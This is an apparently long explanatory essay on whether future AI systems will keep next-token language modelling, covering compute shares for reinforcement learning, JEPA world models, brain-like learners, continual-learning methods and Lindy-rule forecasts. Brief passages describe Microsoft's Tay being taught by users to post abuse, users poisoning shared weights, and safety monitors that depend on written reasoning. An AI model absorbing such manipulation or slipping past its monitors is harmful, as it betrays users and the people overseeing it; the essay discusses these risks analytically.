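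Others argued that Yue's team had studied training runs that were too short or too narrow. Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of simple text operations, then rewarded it for applying two in a row. It learned to chain more than two, which the original model couldn't do even with many attempts.

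Yuan's experiment is the most informative because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand. It suggests that reinforcement learning can build new skills by combining old ones, but the model must already have the old ones. Yue's result probably holds for many training runs of the time. Neither side has shown that a language model can do without pretraining.

### A smaller share, or none

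Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers then shifted towards reinforcement learning, which he considers very inefficient because a long attempt may produce only a single pass-or-fail result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

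Few companies publish how they split compute between pretraining and post-training. The best public figures for very high post-training shares come from Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, until post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Cursor gives an even higher figure for Composer 2.5.

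| Model | Reported compute after pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 5% of total chip time |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | More than 10% of the cost of pretraining |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More than the base model's pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% of the total |

The last figure combines reinforcement learning with other additional training, which for the previous version included more text prediction on code. Composer also specialises in programming, where automatic checks are easy, so a general model may need a different balance. Composer 2.5 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor did not have to pretrain, but Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Even a company that spends most of its compute on later stages seems to think a better base model is worth paying for.

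*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models the whole training process mathematically and finds that pretraining should get the largest share of the compute budget. It also finds that, as the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls.

The share also depends on whether it is measured in compute or tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 2 operations per parameter for each token to generate an attempt, another 2 to check it against a reference copy of the model, and 6 to update the weights. The total is 10 per token, compared with 6 in pretraining. If DeepSeek had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining V4-Pro, the model would have trained on about 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts, in addition to the 33 trillion in pretraining.

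Reinforcement learning's share of the training cost is even higher than its share of the operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning with 30% of the operations would account for 46% of the cost.

Human text is therefore likely to become a smaller share of what a model learns from, even if the amount of text keeps growing. The training stages could also become less distinct. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a single unified stage. The unified stage did better at small and large budgets, but the usual sequence sometimes did better at medium ones. A unified method would remove pretraining as a separate stage, but developers could still use the new method to train on human text.

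### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton want the shift to go much further. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data can't take AI beyond human knowledge and that developers are using up the best of it. They expect experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, to become the main source of learning and eventually far exceed human data in quantity.

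Unlike chatbots, their agents would each have one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. They would act on the world directly, through software or machines, and learn from measured consequences instead of human ratings. A health assistant, for example, could use several months of sleep and heart-rate data to judge whether its advice had worked. The agents could also develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

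DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, so human work made up only 0.1% of the proofs. A system can therefore learn mostly from experience and still need human text to start.

Sutton made a more basic objection to language models in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks achieving goals is the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a real goal because it changes nothing in the world. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what happens when it acts. Sutton argued that without a goal, nothing makes one statement better than another, so the model gets no feedback to learn from while it is in use.

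That is largely right about pretraining. A model that learns from a wrong but popular claim will give it a high probability, and the loss will reward it for doing so. But the objection is weaker against the whole system. A coding agent that runs its tests has a goal and gets feedback from something other than human opinion, and reinforcement learning uses that feedback to change its weights. (The weights then stay fixed in use, which is a separate problem.)

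Patel replied that imitation gives the agent a starting point for learning from experience. The coverage argument supports him, since a model with random weights almost never produces a working program. Sutton could point to Go, where DeepMind's first champion program learned from human games and its successors played better without them. But few jobs reward a beginner's random attempts the way Go does.

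Learning from experience also has a supply problem, because somebody has to build the environments and checkers. Epoch AI gives this as one reason OpenAI didn't simply apply more post-training to GPT-4.5. Suitable data takes time to design and collect, and each new method needs testing. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, Karpathy sees building a large and varied set of good environments as the main challenge.

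Researchers disagree about how long that will hold progress back. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems could first discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, and would then need no more examples of each job than a person does. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* expects data problems to slow such a process significantly. Nobody has yet demonstrated the algorithm that Forethought's argument depends on, so for now the AI systems searching for it would have to be trained with data-hungry methods.

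### Predicting vectors instead of words or pixels

LeCun proposes that machines learn from a different source and with a different objective. According to *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026), he wants them to learn common sense largely by watching, as young animals do. In his example, a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a corner too fast is dangerous, while a person can predict the skid.

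LeCun also argues from the quantity of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. The total is about $10^{14}$ bytes, several times as much as the text in a large training set when he made the comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has since been trained on 33 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each is about the same amount. But Finzi and colleagues found, when they compared images with text, that the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

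Most of the detail in a video is impossible to predict. When a glass falls off a table, a model can predict that it will hit the floor, but not where each splinter will go. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids predicting the splinters. It works on two related pieces of data, such as a video frame $x$ from before a robot pushes the glass and a frame $y$ from after. An encoder $E$ turns each frame into a vector. A predictor $P$ receives the first vector and the robot's action $a$, and tries to produce the second vector. Training reduces the distance

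$$\big\lVert P(E(x),a)-E(y)\big\rVert .$$

The encoder can leave out details that are impossible to predict, but it can also leave out everything. If it gives every frame the same vector, the predictor is always right and the distance is zero, even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse, which is unrelated to the model collapse caused by synthetic data.

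There are two common ways to keep the encoder from giving every frame the same vector. One, used in V-JEPA 2, is to have a second encoder produce the target vector. The second encoder's weights are a slowly updated average of the first's, and the loss doesn't adjust them directly. The other is to add a penalty when the vectors for different frames are too similar.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the present scene and a picture of the goal. It tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal:

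$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\big\lVert P(E(x),a_1,\dots,a_H)-E(\text{goal})\big\rVert .$$

The robot carries out the first action, takes another picture and plans again. Because the system searches for actions as it runs, a developer can give it a new goal without retraining it. Replanning also limits the build-up of errors that LeCun criticises in language models.

### What these models have shown

In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model with about 1 billion parameters trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned to predict vector representations of hidden parts of each video. It reached 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising brief hand movements. Meta then trained a version that also takes a robot's actions as input, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories new to the model, robot arms using this version picked up a cup and put it in the right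 place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

That is impressive for so little robot data, but people had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and planning each action took about 16 seconds. The results were also sensitive to the camera's position.

V-JEPA 2's million hours of video is also a small training set compared with those of leading language models. Villalobos and colleagues assume that a second of video corresponds to about 30 tokens of text. By that rough conversion, V-JEPA 2 was trained on the equivalent of 108 billion tokens, about 0.3% as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Video models may therefore have a lot of room to improve with scale, but nobody has yet tested this with a JEPA the size of a leading language model.

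VL-JEPA, from December 2025, applies the idea to questions about images and video. It predicts a vector for the meaning of the answer, and a separate decoder turns the vector into words only when needed. "The lamp went out" and "the room went dark" can have nearby vectors, so training doesn't penalise the model for failing to match the exact wording. With half as many trainable parameters, VL-JEPA did better than an ordinary token-predicting model that used the same visual encoder and data. When it described a video continuously, decoding only when needed cut the number of decoding steps by a factor of 2.85 with similar quality.

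VL-JEPA, one of the strongest examples of LeCun's approach, has only 1.6 billion parameters and matches some older vision-language models, but not the leading ones. It also uses language modelling, because it starts partly from weights trained to predict text. Its predictor is built from layers of Meta's Llama 3.2, and its text encoder is derived from Google's Gemma.

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is much smaller, with about 15 million parameters, and trains on a single chip in a few hours. It learns directly from images and actions. One loss term trains it to predict the next image's vector, and another keeps the vectors spread out in a normal distribution. Researchers have to tune one setting for the loss instead of six. The model planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and did about as well on several simulated control tasks, but it did worse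 in one of the simplest environments.

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which announced more than $1 billion in funding in March 2026. The company has not publicly shown a general system that competes with language models, so the case for its approach rests on research models like these. They provide good evidence that predicting vectors works for perception and short physical tasks, but almost none about law, programming or mathematics, where most of the relevant data is text.

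Even robotics systems still use language models. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0 start from models trained on text and images, which helps them follow instructions and recognise unfamiliar objects. Future robots may well combine a model of motion trained on video with a language model that interprets the task.

### Is a language model already a world model?

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that choosing between language models and world models is a mistake. He defines a world model by its possible states, its possible actions and a transition rule $T$ that gives the next state. For a language model, the state $s$ is the text so far, an action $a$ adds one token, and the transition is

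$$T(s,a)=s\cdot a,$$

where the dot means putting the token at the end. He concludes that language models are a special case of world models.

The definition holds, but it shows very little, because a program that types random letters would also count as a world model. In an ordinary world model, the transition rule contains what the system has learned, such as where a glass lands after a push. Here the rule only appends a token. Dubois concedes that this transition is trivial and that all the content lies in the policy, the part that chooses the token.

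A better version of the claim treats the model's predictions as the transition. If the text contains a computer command, the model can predict what the computer will print. The command is the action, and the output is part of the next state. The model must have learned something to predict that output correctly. Dubois cites recent work in which language models predict the results of actions in text-based environments this way.

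He also cites evidence from inside the networks. Researchers could read the whole board with more than 99% accuracy from the internal vectors of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Similar studies found chess positions in chess models and geographic locations in Llama 2. These results undermine the claim that predicting tokens can never produce a model of what the tokens describe.

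Such models of the world can still be unreliable. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in New York. It learned to give almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

Dubois's paper is most useful for its description of the steps between the two approaches. The training objective can move from predicting several tokens to predicting a summary of the coming text, then the model's own next internal vector, and finally the vector of a future observation after an action. The first three steps can use internet text, but the last needs records of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. Dubois estimates that there are about $10^9$ such samples, compared with $10^{13}$ tokens of text. Ordinary video partly fills this gap, but it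 seldom records which action caused each change. Because developers can change the objective gradually while still training on text, his argument supports a changed form of language modelling more than a quick move to JEPA.

### A brain-like successor

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, makes the sharpest case against future AI systems keeping language modelling. He considers himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning he expects language models to stop short of AI that radically changes the world. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he regrets the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter. He compares them to chess engines, which keep improving without becoming able to take over the world.

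Byrnes's alternative is an algorithm closer to the one he thinks the human cortex uses. People invented language, farming and science without earlier text to imitate, so a learning system doesn't need text pretraining to become intelligent. He also thinks GPT-4's scale, or much less, would be plenty with the right algorithm, since he estimates that the brain does fewer calculations per second than one good chip. In his forecast, developers could drop both language modelling and much of today's scale.

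The brain shows that another route exists, but not that researchers will find it soon. Byrnes withholds some of his technical reasons because he fears they could speed up dangerous research, which makes this part of his case hard to assess. His revised claim is also harder to test than the old one, because rising benchmark scores no longer count against it unless the benchmarks test the abilities he has in mind.

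Byrnes's critics reply that a new method could build on language models even if language models aren't enough. Developers could add the missing learning algorithm to a model that already knows a great deal, or use language models to help search for the algorithm. They would have an obvious commercial reason to try this first. Byrnes might answer that a truly efficient learner wouldn't need the head start. But it would probably still read, because reading is the quickest way to learn what other people know. Future systems could therefore still learn from human text even if they were no longer trained by next-token prediction.

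Some researchers who helped build today's systems also want new learning methods. In *OpenAI Co-Founder Sutskever Joins the Skeptics*, Palazzolo reports growing doubt among researchers that reinforcement learning can take models to AGI. One of the doubters is Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Those models made reinforcement learning central to the industry.

Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that a model has no good way to update its knowledge when it fails. He wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get unstuck. Reinforcement learning is meant to teach models from their failures, but it does so during training, over many attempts, while Tworek wants a model to learn from the problem it is working on.

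Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The Decoder reports that he still thinks AGI could arrive by 2029, with continual learning as the main approach. His criticism deserves attention because he knows the present methods well, but he also has a company to promote, and its new algorithms have not yet been publicly shown to work.

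## Training once and then freezing the weights

Most systems in use can't learn from the problem they are working on, which is Tworek's complaint. Suppose an accountant tells her AI assistant that invoices over €500 need a second signature. The assistant can follow the rule for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. Continual learning means that a system keeps improving from what it encounters in use and retains those improvements.

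### Why developers freeze the weights

A company normally serves all its users with one set of weights. If those weights learned from conversations, one customer's invoice rule or private information could turn up in another customer's answers. Malicious users could also teach the model to misbehave. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting abuse. Separate weights for each user would avoid these problems, but would make it less efficient for servers to process many users' requests together.

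New training can also erase old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model with two weights shows how. Its answer to the input $(x_1,x_2)$ is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 10. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 0.

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Answer to A (10) | Answer to B (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A only | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
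| Task A, then task B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both tasks together | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Training on task B changes only the first weight, because the second has no effect on the answer to B. The model then gets B right but A wrong. It could do both tasks with the right weights, as the last row shows, but the loss on task B contains no information about task A. The same thing can happen in large networks, even with billions of weights, because their skills share many of them. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but every update then takes more compute.

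Testing is another reason to freeze the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing the published file. But if the model behaves differently, the old test results no longer describe it, even if the file is unchanged.

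### What developers use instead

The simplest substitute for learning is a long context. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. However, a model that writes 100 tokens a second fills that window in under three hours, and attention over that many tokens takes a lot of memory. Once the window is full, the software has to drop or summarise some of the text.

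Retrieval keeps documents and past conversations outside the model and inserts the relevant ones into its context. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), memory systems for assistants typically choose them by similarity to the current question. This works for the invoice rule if the accountant asks about invoices, but less well if the lesson was that one client's spreadsheets count refunds twice, because a later question about annual profit may not resemble that conversation.

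A model can also write notes for itself and read them at the start of each session. People can check and correct these notes, which is an advantage over changed weights. But a note contains only what the model identified and put into words, and many skills are hard to pass on that way.

Retraining does change the weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives the example of updating a chatbot every hour with new knowledge from the internet. In the standard research setup, developers train the model on new data at each step, then test it on all the data so far. Most methods focus on keeping the model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Even hourly updates wouldn't teach the model the accountant's rule unless her conversation was in the training data, and even then, a single mention among billions of tokens would probably have little effect.

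### Learning while reading

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is in use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) continue next-token training on whatever the model is reading.

1. It reads about 1,000 tokens, and the program computes the usual next-token loss.
2. One step of gradient descent changes some of the weights.
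3. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

If $L_i$ is the average loss on the $i$th group of tokens and $\eta$ is the step size, the update is

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\nabla L_i(W_{i-1}).$$

The model updates its weights 128 times while processing a text of 128,000 tokens. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it has to store older information mainly in the weights.

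Pretraining normally optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, so they don't necessarily improve quickly when updated. During training, the researchers therefore ran the whole update procedure on each text and then adjusted the *starting* weights to reduce the loss measured along the way. To limit forgetting, they updated only the last quarter of the layers and gave each of these a second sub-network that stays fixed.

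With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, the model had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention on texts of 128,000 tokens, and it was 2.7 times as fast. But when the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the model found it only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The model had learned what helps to predict the coming text and lost the details, much like the overloaded memory in the locker example.

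*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to existing models with up to 14 billion parameters, among the largest in this line of work. The method updates one matrix in some of the sub-networks and leaves attention unchanged. Each model was given the same extra training with and without the method. On a test of finding and combining information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.7% with the method and 74.3% without it, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% with it and 67.9% without.

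The gains are useful but modest, and they come from models far smaller than the leading ones. The weights also return to their original values at the end of each document, so the accountant would have to explain her rule again the next day.

### Titans: storing what is surprising

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a separate memory to a model that uses attention for recent text. The memory is a small neural network $M$. For each token, the layer computes a key $k$ and a value $v$, as attention does, and the memory tries to produce the value from the key. The researchers use the gradient of its squared error as a measure of surprise:

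$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2,$$

$$M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t.$$

If the memory already returns 30 for Cem's locker, reading the number again produces no new surprise. If Cem moves to locker 45, the error is large and the memory changes. $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the memory changes in response to the error. $\eta_t$ carries over some earlier surprise, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. $\alpha_t$ sets how much the memory forgets. With a single layer, no carry-over and no forgetting, this is the delta rule from the locker example. Titans can use several layers, which lets the memory store more complicated relations.

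The largest published version of Titans had 760 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens. It averaged 52.5% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer. In the hardest of three tests that involved finding hidden information, the best version found it 95% of the time in texts of 16,000 tokens, while Mamba-2 never did. *Titans Revisited* (2025) cautions that the original results were hard to reproduce because the researchers published no code and left several design choices unclear.

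### Nested Learning: parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen model to a person with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, attention responds to every token, while the sub-networks that store most of the knowledge never change. The paper's design, Hope, fills the range between these extremes with a chain of sub-networks that update at different rates, perhaps one every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. When a fast one overwrites something, a slower one may still have it and can help restore it.

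The largest version of Hope, trained from scratch with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 58.0% on language and common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. The transformer was better at recall, scoring 67.3% on one test of extracting facts from documents, while Hope scored 41.9%.

They also converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their most relevant experiment is a full-sized version of the two-task example, in which models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very few speakers, from material in their context. When ordinary models studied the two languages one after the other, their scores fell almost to the level they had reached from pretraining alone. Hope with three additional levels of memory nearly matched ordinary models' scores from studying each language separately.

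This is better evidence about forgetting than a higher average score on standard tests would be. But the experiment covered only two languages in sequence, so it doesn't show that a model could learn from months of varied work.

### From one document to the next

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) separates adapting within one text from learning that lasts, and proposes testing for lasting learning after removing the original text. In the accountant's case, the assistant should still know the invoice rule next week, recognise it in different words and remember it after learning other rules. It shouldn't start asking for second signatures on holiday requests. If the company raises the limit to €800, the assistant should stop using the old limit.

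A lower loss on the rest of a document does not establish any of this. The *Nested Learning* paper itself classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the knowledge disappears when the context does.

Saving the changed weights would take little storage. The 760-million-parameter version of Tandon's model updates 88 million parameters, which take up 176 megabytes per user at two bytes each. Deciding which changes to keep is much harder. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) finds that no fixed method of test-time training works consistently well, so it trains a policy to choose how the model should update itself and to save sets of weight changes for reuse on later questions. In its tests, this nearly doubled the measured benefit compared with answering without updates.

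Another approach gives the model a periodic "sleep" phase that moves lessons from its context into its long-term weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counts 87 papers on updating weights during use and describes the field as growing fast. Nobody has yet shown publicly that these methods work over months in a leading commercial model.

### Does human-level work require continual learning?

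In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that freezing the weights limits what models can do. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play well the first time. Patel thinks this would fail however good the notes were, and that people teach language models in much the same way. In his view, employees are valuable largely because they build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements as they work.

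As part of his wider case for a new kind of system, Byrnes emphasises open-ended learning, in which each new idea builds on the last. He thinks language models would probably need some form of it to reach AGI.

Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, interviews Zuzanna Stamirowska, the head of Pathway, who says her company saw retrieval, context and memory as bottlenecks and considers transformers badly suited to learning from experience. Pathway is developing a rival architecture, so she has a commercial interest in this view. The model they discuss has only 150 million parameters.

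The reply is that context and retraining may be enough. A person needs months to learn a job partly because people read slowly and start with little relevant knowledge. A model has already learned accounting in training, and it could read a firm's entire manual in a few minutes. The developer could add what it can't learn from context to the next version, using experience from thousands of copies doing similar work, which is more practice than any employee gets. The saxophone example also depends on a physical skill, while much office work consists of facts and procedures that people write down.

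The growth in METR's time horizons gives this reply some support, because that growth can be explained without weight updates during the tasks. Many researchers would have expected a model to need more than a context window and some notes for tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so they hardly test the knowledge that comes from staying in one job. In a small comparison in 2025, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an experienced employee about one to three hours. A model could therefore have a long time horizon and still perform like a very capable new employee.

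Better evidence would come from giving a model the same job for months and measuring whether it gets faster and makes fewer mistakes. Patel's argument would be much weaker if a frozen model with good notes improved as quickly as a person. But if the model stopped improving after the first week, showing that it can complete longer, separate tasks wouldn't refute him.

### What a learning system would keep

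Continual learning would change how developers update a system without necessarily changing what it learns from. Tandon's model uses the next-token loss both before release and while it reads. Feng's method writes information about upcoming tokens into the weights. Titans gives its memory a different objective, but the rest of the model still learns to predict text.

Some of the newest methods depend on language models even more directly. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adapts existing models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using at most 2 billion tokens of extra training. *Titan-Llama* (2026) attaches a trainable memory to a pretrained model and freezes the original weights.

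Scale also seems to matter. When Tandon's team updated only 1 or 3 of a model's 24 layers, the model made poorer use of long texts than one with full attention. Updating 6 layers closed this gap, probably because the model could store more of what it read. Above roughly 760 million parameters or 48 billion training tokens, the method also gained about as much from additional training compute as full attention did. This is encouraging for larger models, though applying the result to them means extrapolating from small ones.

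Byrnes's brain-like learner could do without pretraining on text, so future systems could learn continually and still drop language modelling. Byrnes also expects open-ended learning to remove some of the reasons that today's language models behave well, because their behaviour would depend less on what they absorbed from human writing. Some people who share this concern still prefer adding open-ended learning to language models, because developers could add it in stages and study each stage before starting the next.

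Over the next several years, the most likely change is a frozen core with small trainable additions for each user or company. Everyone could still share most of the weights, and a developer could delete an addition that had learned something harmful. Each addition would need its own tests, because a safe core doesn't guarantee that the combined system is safe.

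## How to forecast which parts will last

A forecast that future systems will have a frozen core with trainable additions covers only one part of their design. Predicting what the leading systems of 2030 will contain requires a forecast for each part, preferably with a probability, because people use "likely" for anything from 55% to 95%. The history of language models gives some idea of how fast their parts change.

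### How fast earlier parts gave way

The table lists five replacements. "Wide use" means that several leading developers had adopted the new part. Deciding when that happened takes judgement, so the dates could be off by a year.

| Earlier part | Replacement | First published | Wide use | Fate of the earlier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | Transformer | 2017 | 2019 | Dropped, then partly revived in hybrids |
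| Dense layers | Mixture of experts | 2017 | 2024 | Changed |
| Absolute position encodings | Rotary encodings | 2021 | 2023 | Changed |
| Adam, a rule for adjusting weights | Muon | 2024 | 2025 | Demoted in several large open models |
| Human-preference training | Verifiable rewards | 2024 | 2025 | Demoted to one stage among several |

Position encodings exist because attention by itself ignores word order. The original transformer added a position signal to each token's vector. Rotary encodings instead rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them.

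Mixture of experts took longest to catch on. The idea dates from 1991, and Google applied it to very large language models in 2017, but most leading open models adopted it only around 2024. Human-preference training took five years to get from a 2017 paper to ChatGPT, then lost its central place to verifiable rewards within about three more years.

The delays range from one to seven years, with a median of two, so most parts of a leading system in 2030 have probably been published already or will be by 2028. The table leaves out the many proposals that failed, so a promising new paper may still be unlikely to be adopted.

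None of the five replaced text prediction. In the first four cases, developers could train the old and new versions on the same text and see which had the lower loss. A rival to text prediction would have a different loss, so developers would have to compare finished systems, which takes far more time and money. This is one reason to expect the training objective to change more slowly than other parts.

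### The Lindy rule

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its simplest form, a component of age $a$ lasts at least $t$ more years with probability

$$P=\frac{a}{a+t}.$$

The formula follows from assuming only that today is a random moment in the component's life. If the component is $a$ years old and will last $T$ years in total, the fraction of its life already over, $a/T$, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The component lasts at least another $t$ years if $T$ is at least $a+t$. This means the fraction is at most $a/(a+t)$, which has probability $a/(a+t)$. Setting $t=a$ gives one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age.

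| Component | Starting year | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural language modelling | 2003 | 23 | 23/27, or 85% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 9/13, or 69% |
| Chain of thought | 2022 | 4 | 4/8, or 50% |

Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), a reply to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He counts the transformer as nine years old and modern deep learning as sixteen, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. If the last such advance came $a$ years ago, the chance of another within $t$ years is $t/(a+t)$, which reaches 25% when $t=a/3$. Alexander therefore gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within five.

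Alexander asks when a new method will arrive, but forecasting which parts will last means estimating when the old ones will be dropped. The two events can be years apart, as they were for mixture of experts. He expects a short gap next time, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computers. That is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips. But mixture-of-experts models also needed years of work on unstable training and on moving data between chips, which more hardware alone would not have solved.

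He also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale, but would try the available alternatives within months if progress stopped. If he is right, the chance of a replacement is low now and would rise sharply after a stall. Under the Lindy formula, that chance instead declines smoothly with age, whatever happens to the technology.

### Why age is a weak guide

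The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Claude Shannon modelled English text statistically in 1948, and counting from then gives language modelling a 95% chance of lasting to 2030. Counting from 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT combined a transformer with pretraining on text, gives 67%. Chain of thought's chance drops from 50% to 33% if we count from the first reasoning model in 2024.

The start date should match the claim being forecast. Neural language modelling existed in 2003 but only became central to the most capable AI systems much later, so if age is the only evidence, 85% is too high an estimate of the chance that it will stay *central*.

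The LSTM shows how much the choice of starting date matters. In 2017 it was 20 years old, so the rule would have given it a 91% chance of lasting two more years. By 2019 the transformer had replaced it in leading language models. A 91% forecast should sometimes fail, but in 2017 the LSTM had dominated language processing for only about three years, and counting from the start of that period lowers the forecast to 60%.

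The formula also doesn't account for the kind of thing being forecast, so it gives the transformer the same chance of lasting as a nine-year-old restaurant. Neural network designs that once dominated a field would be a better comparison, but there are too few of them to estimate a reliable rate. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, led computer vision for about nine years after 2012, and the LSTM led language processing for three or four. The transformer has already matched the longer of these runs.

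The formula also measures age in years, although replacements come from research. Suppose that research effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and will keep doing so. Measured in total effort instead of years, the transformer's chance of lasting to 2030 is

$$\frac{2^{9/2}-1}{2^{13/2}-1}\approx 24\%,$$

far below 69%. The doubling time is only an illustration, but it shows how much the assumption of constant effort matters.

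Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers usually roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He suspects that AI will progress faster than this rule predicts, partly because AI systems will do some of the research. However, much of the extra effort goes into improving transformers, which makes them more likely to last. The 24% is therefore probably too low, and the formula is best used as a rough first guess.

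### Six likely parts and one unlikely combination

Suppose a forecaster gives each of six parts an 80% chance of staying central until 2030. The parts are language modelling, left-to-right prediction, attention, the tokenizer, written reasoning and frozen weights. If their fates are independent, the chance that all six stay is

$$0.8^6\approx 26\%.$$

There is a 74% chance that at least one of the six parts will not last. But the expected number that will last is 4.8, and there is a 90% chance that at least four will. The systems of 2030 could therefore resemble today's and still differ from them in an important way.

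The six fates aren't really independent. A system that dropped language modelling would probably have no use for a text tokenizer or for reasoning written in words. To include this, suppose there is a 10% chance of a complete break that removes all six parts. For each part to keep its overall 80%, it must survive with a probability of about 89% when no break occurs. The chance that all six stay is then

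$$0.9\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^6\approx 44\%.$$

If the six always stayed or went together, it would be 80%. A forecaster who considers only one part at a time will miss this difference.

The same arithmetic applies to safety methods. If a monitor needs both written reasoning and unchanged weights, and each independently has an 80% chance of lasting, there is a 64% chance that both will last.

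### If powerful AI arrives soon

Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey they cite has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

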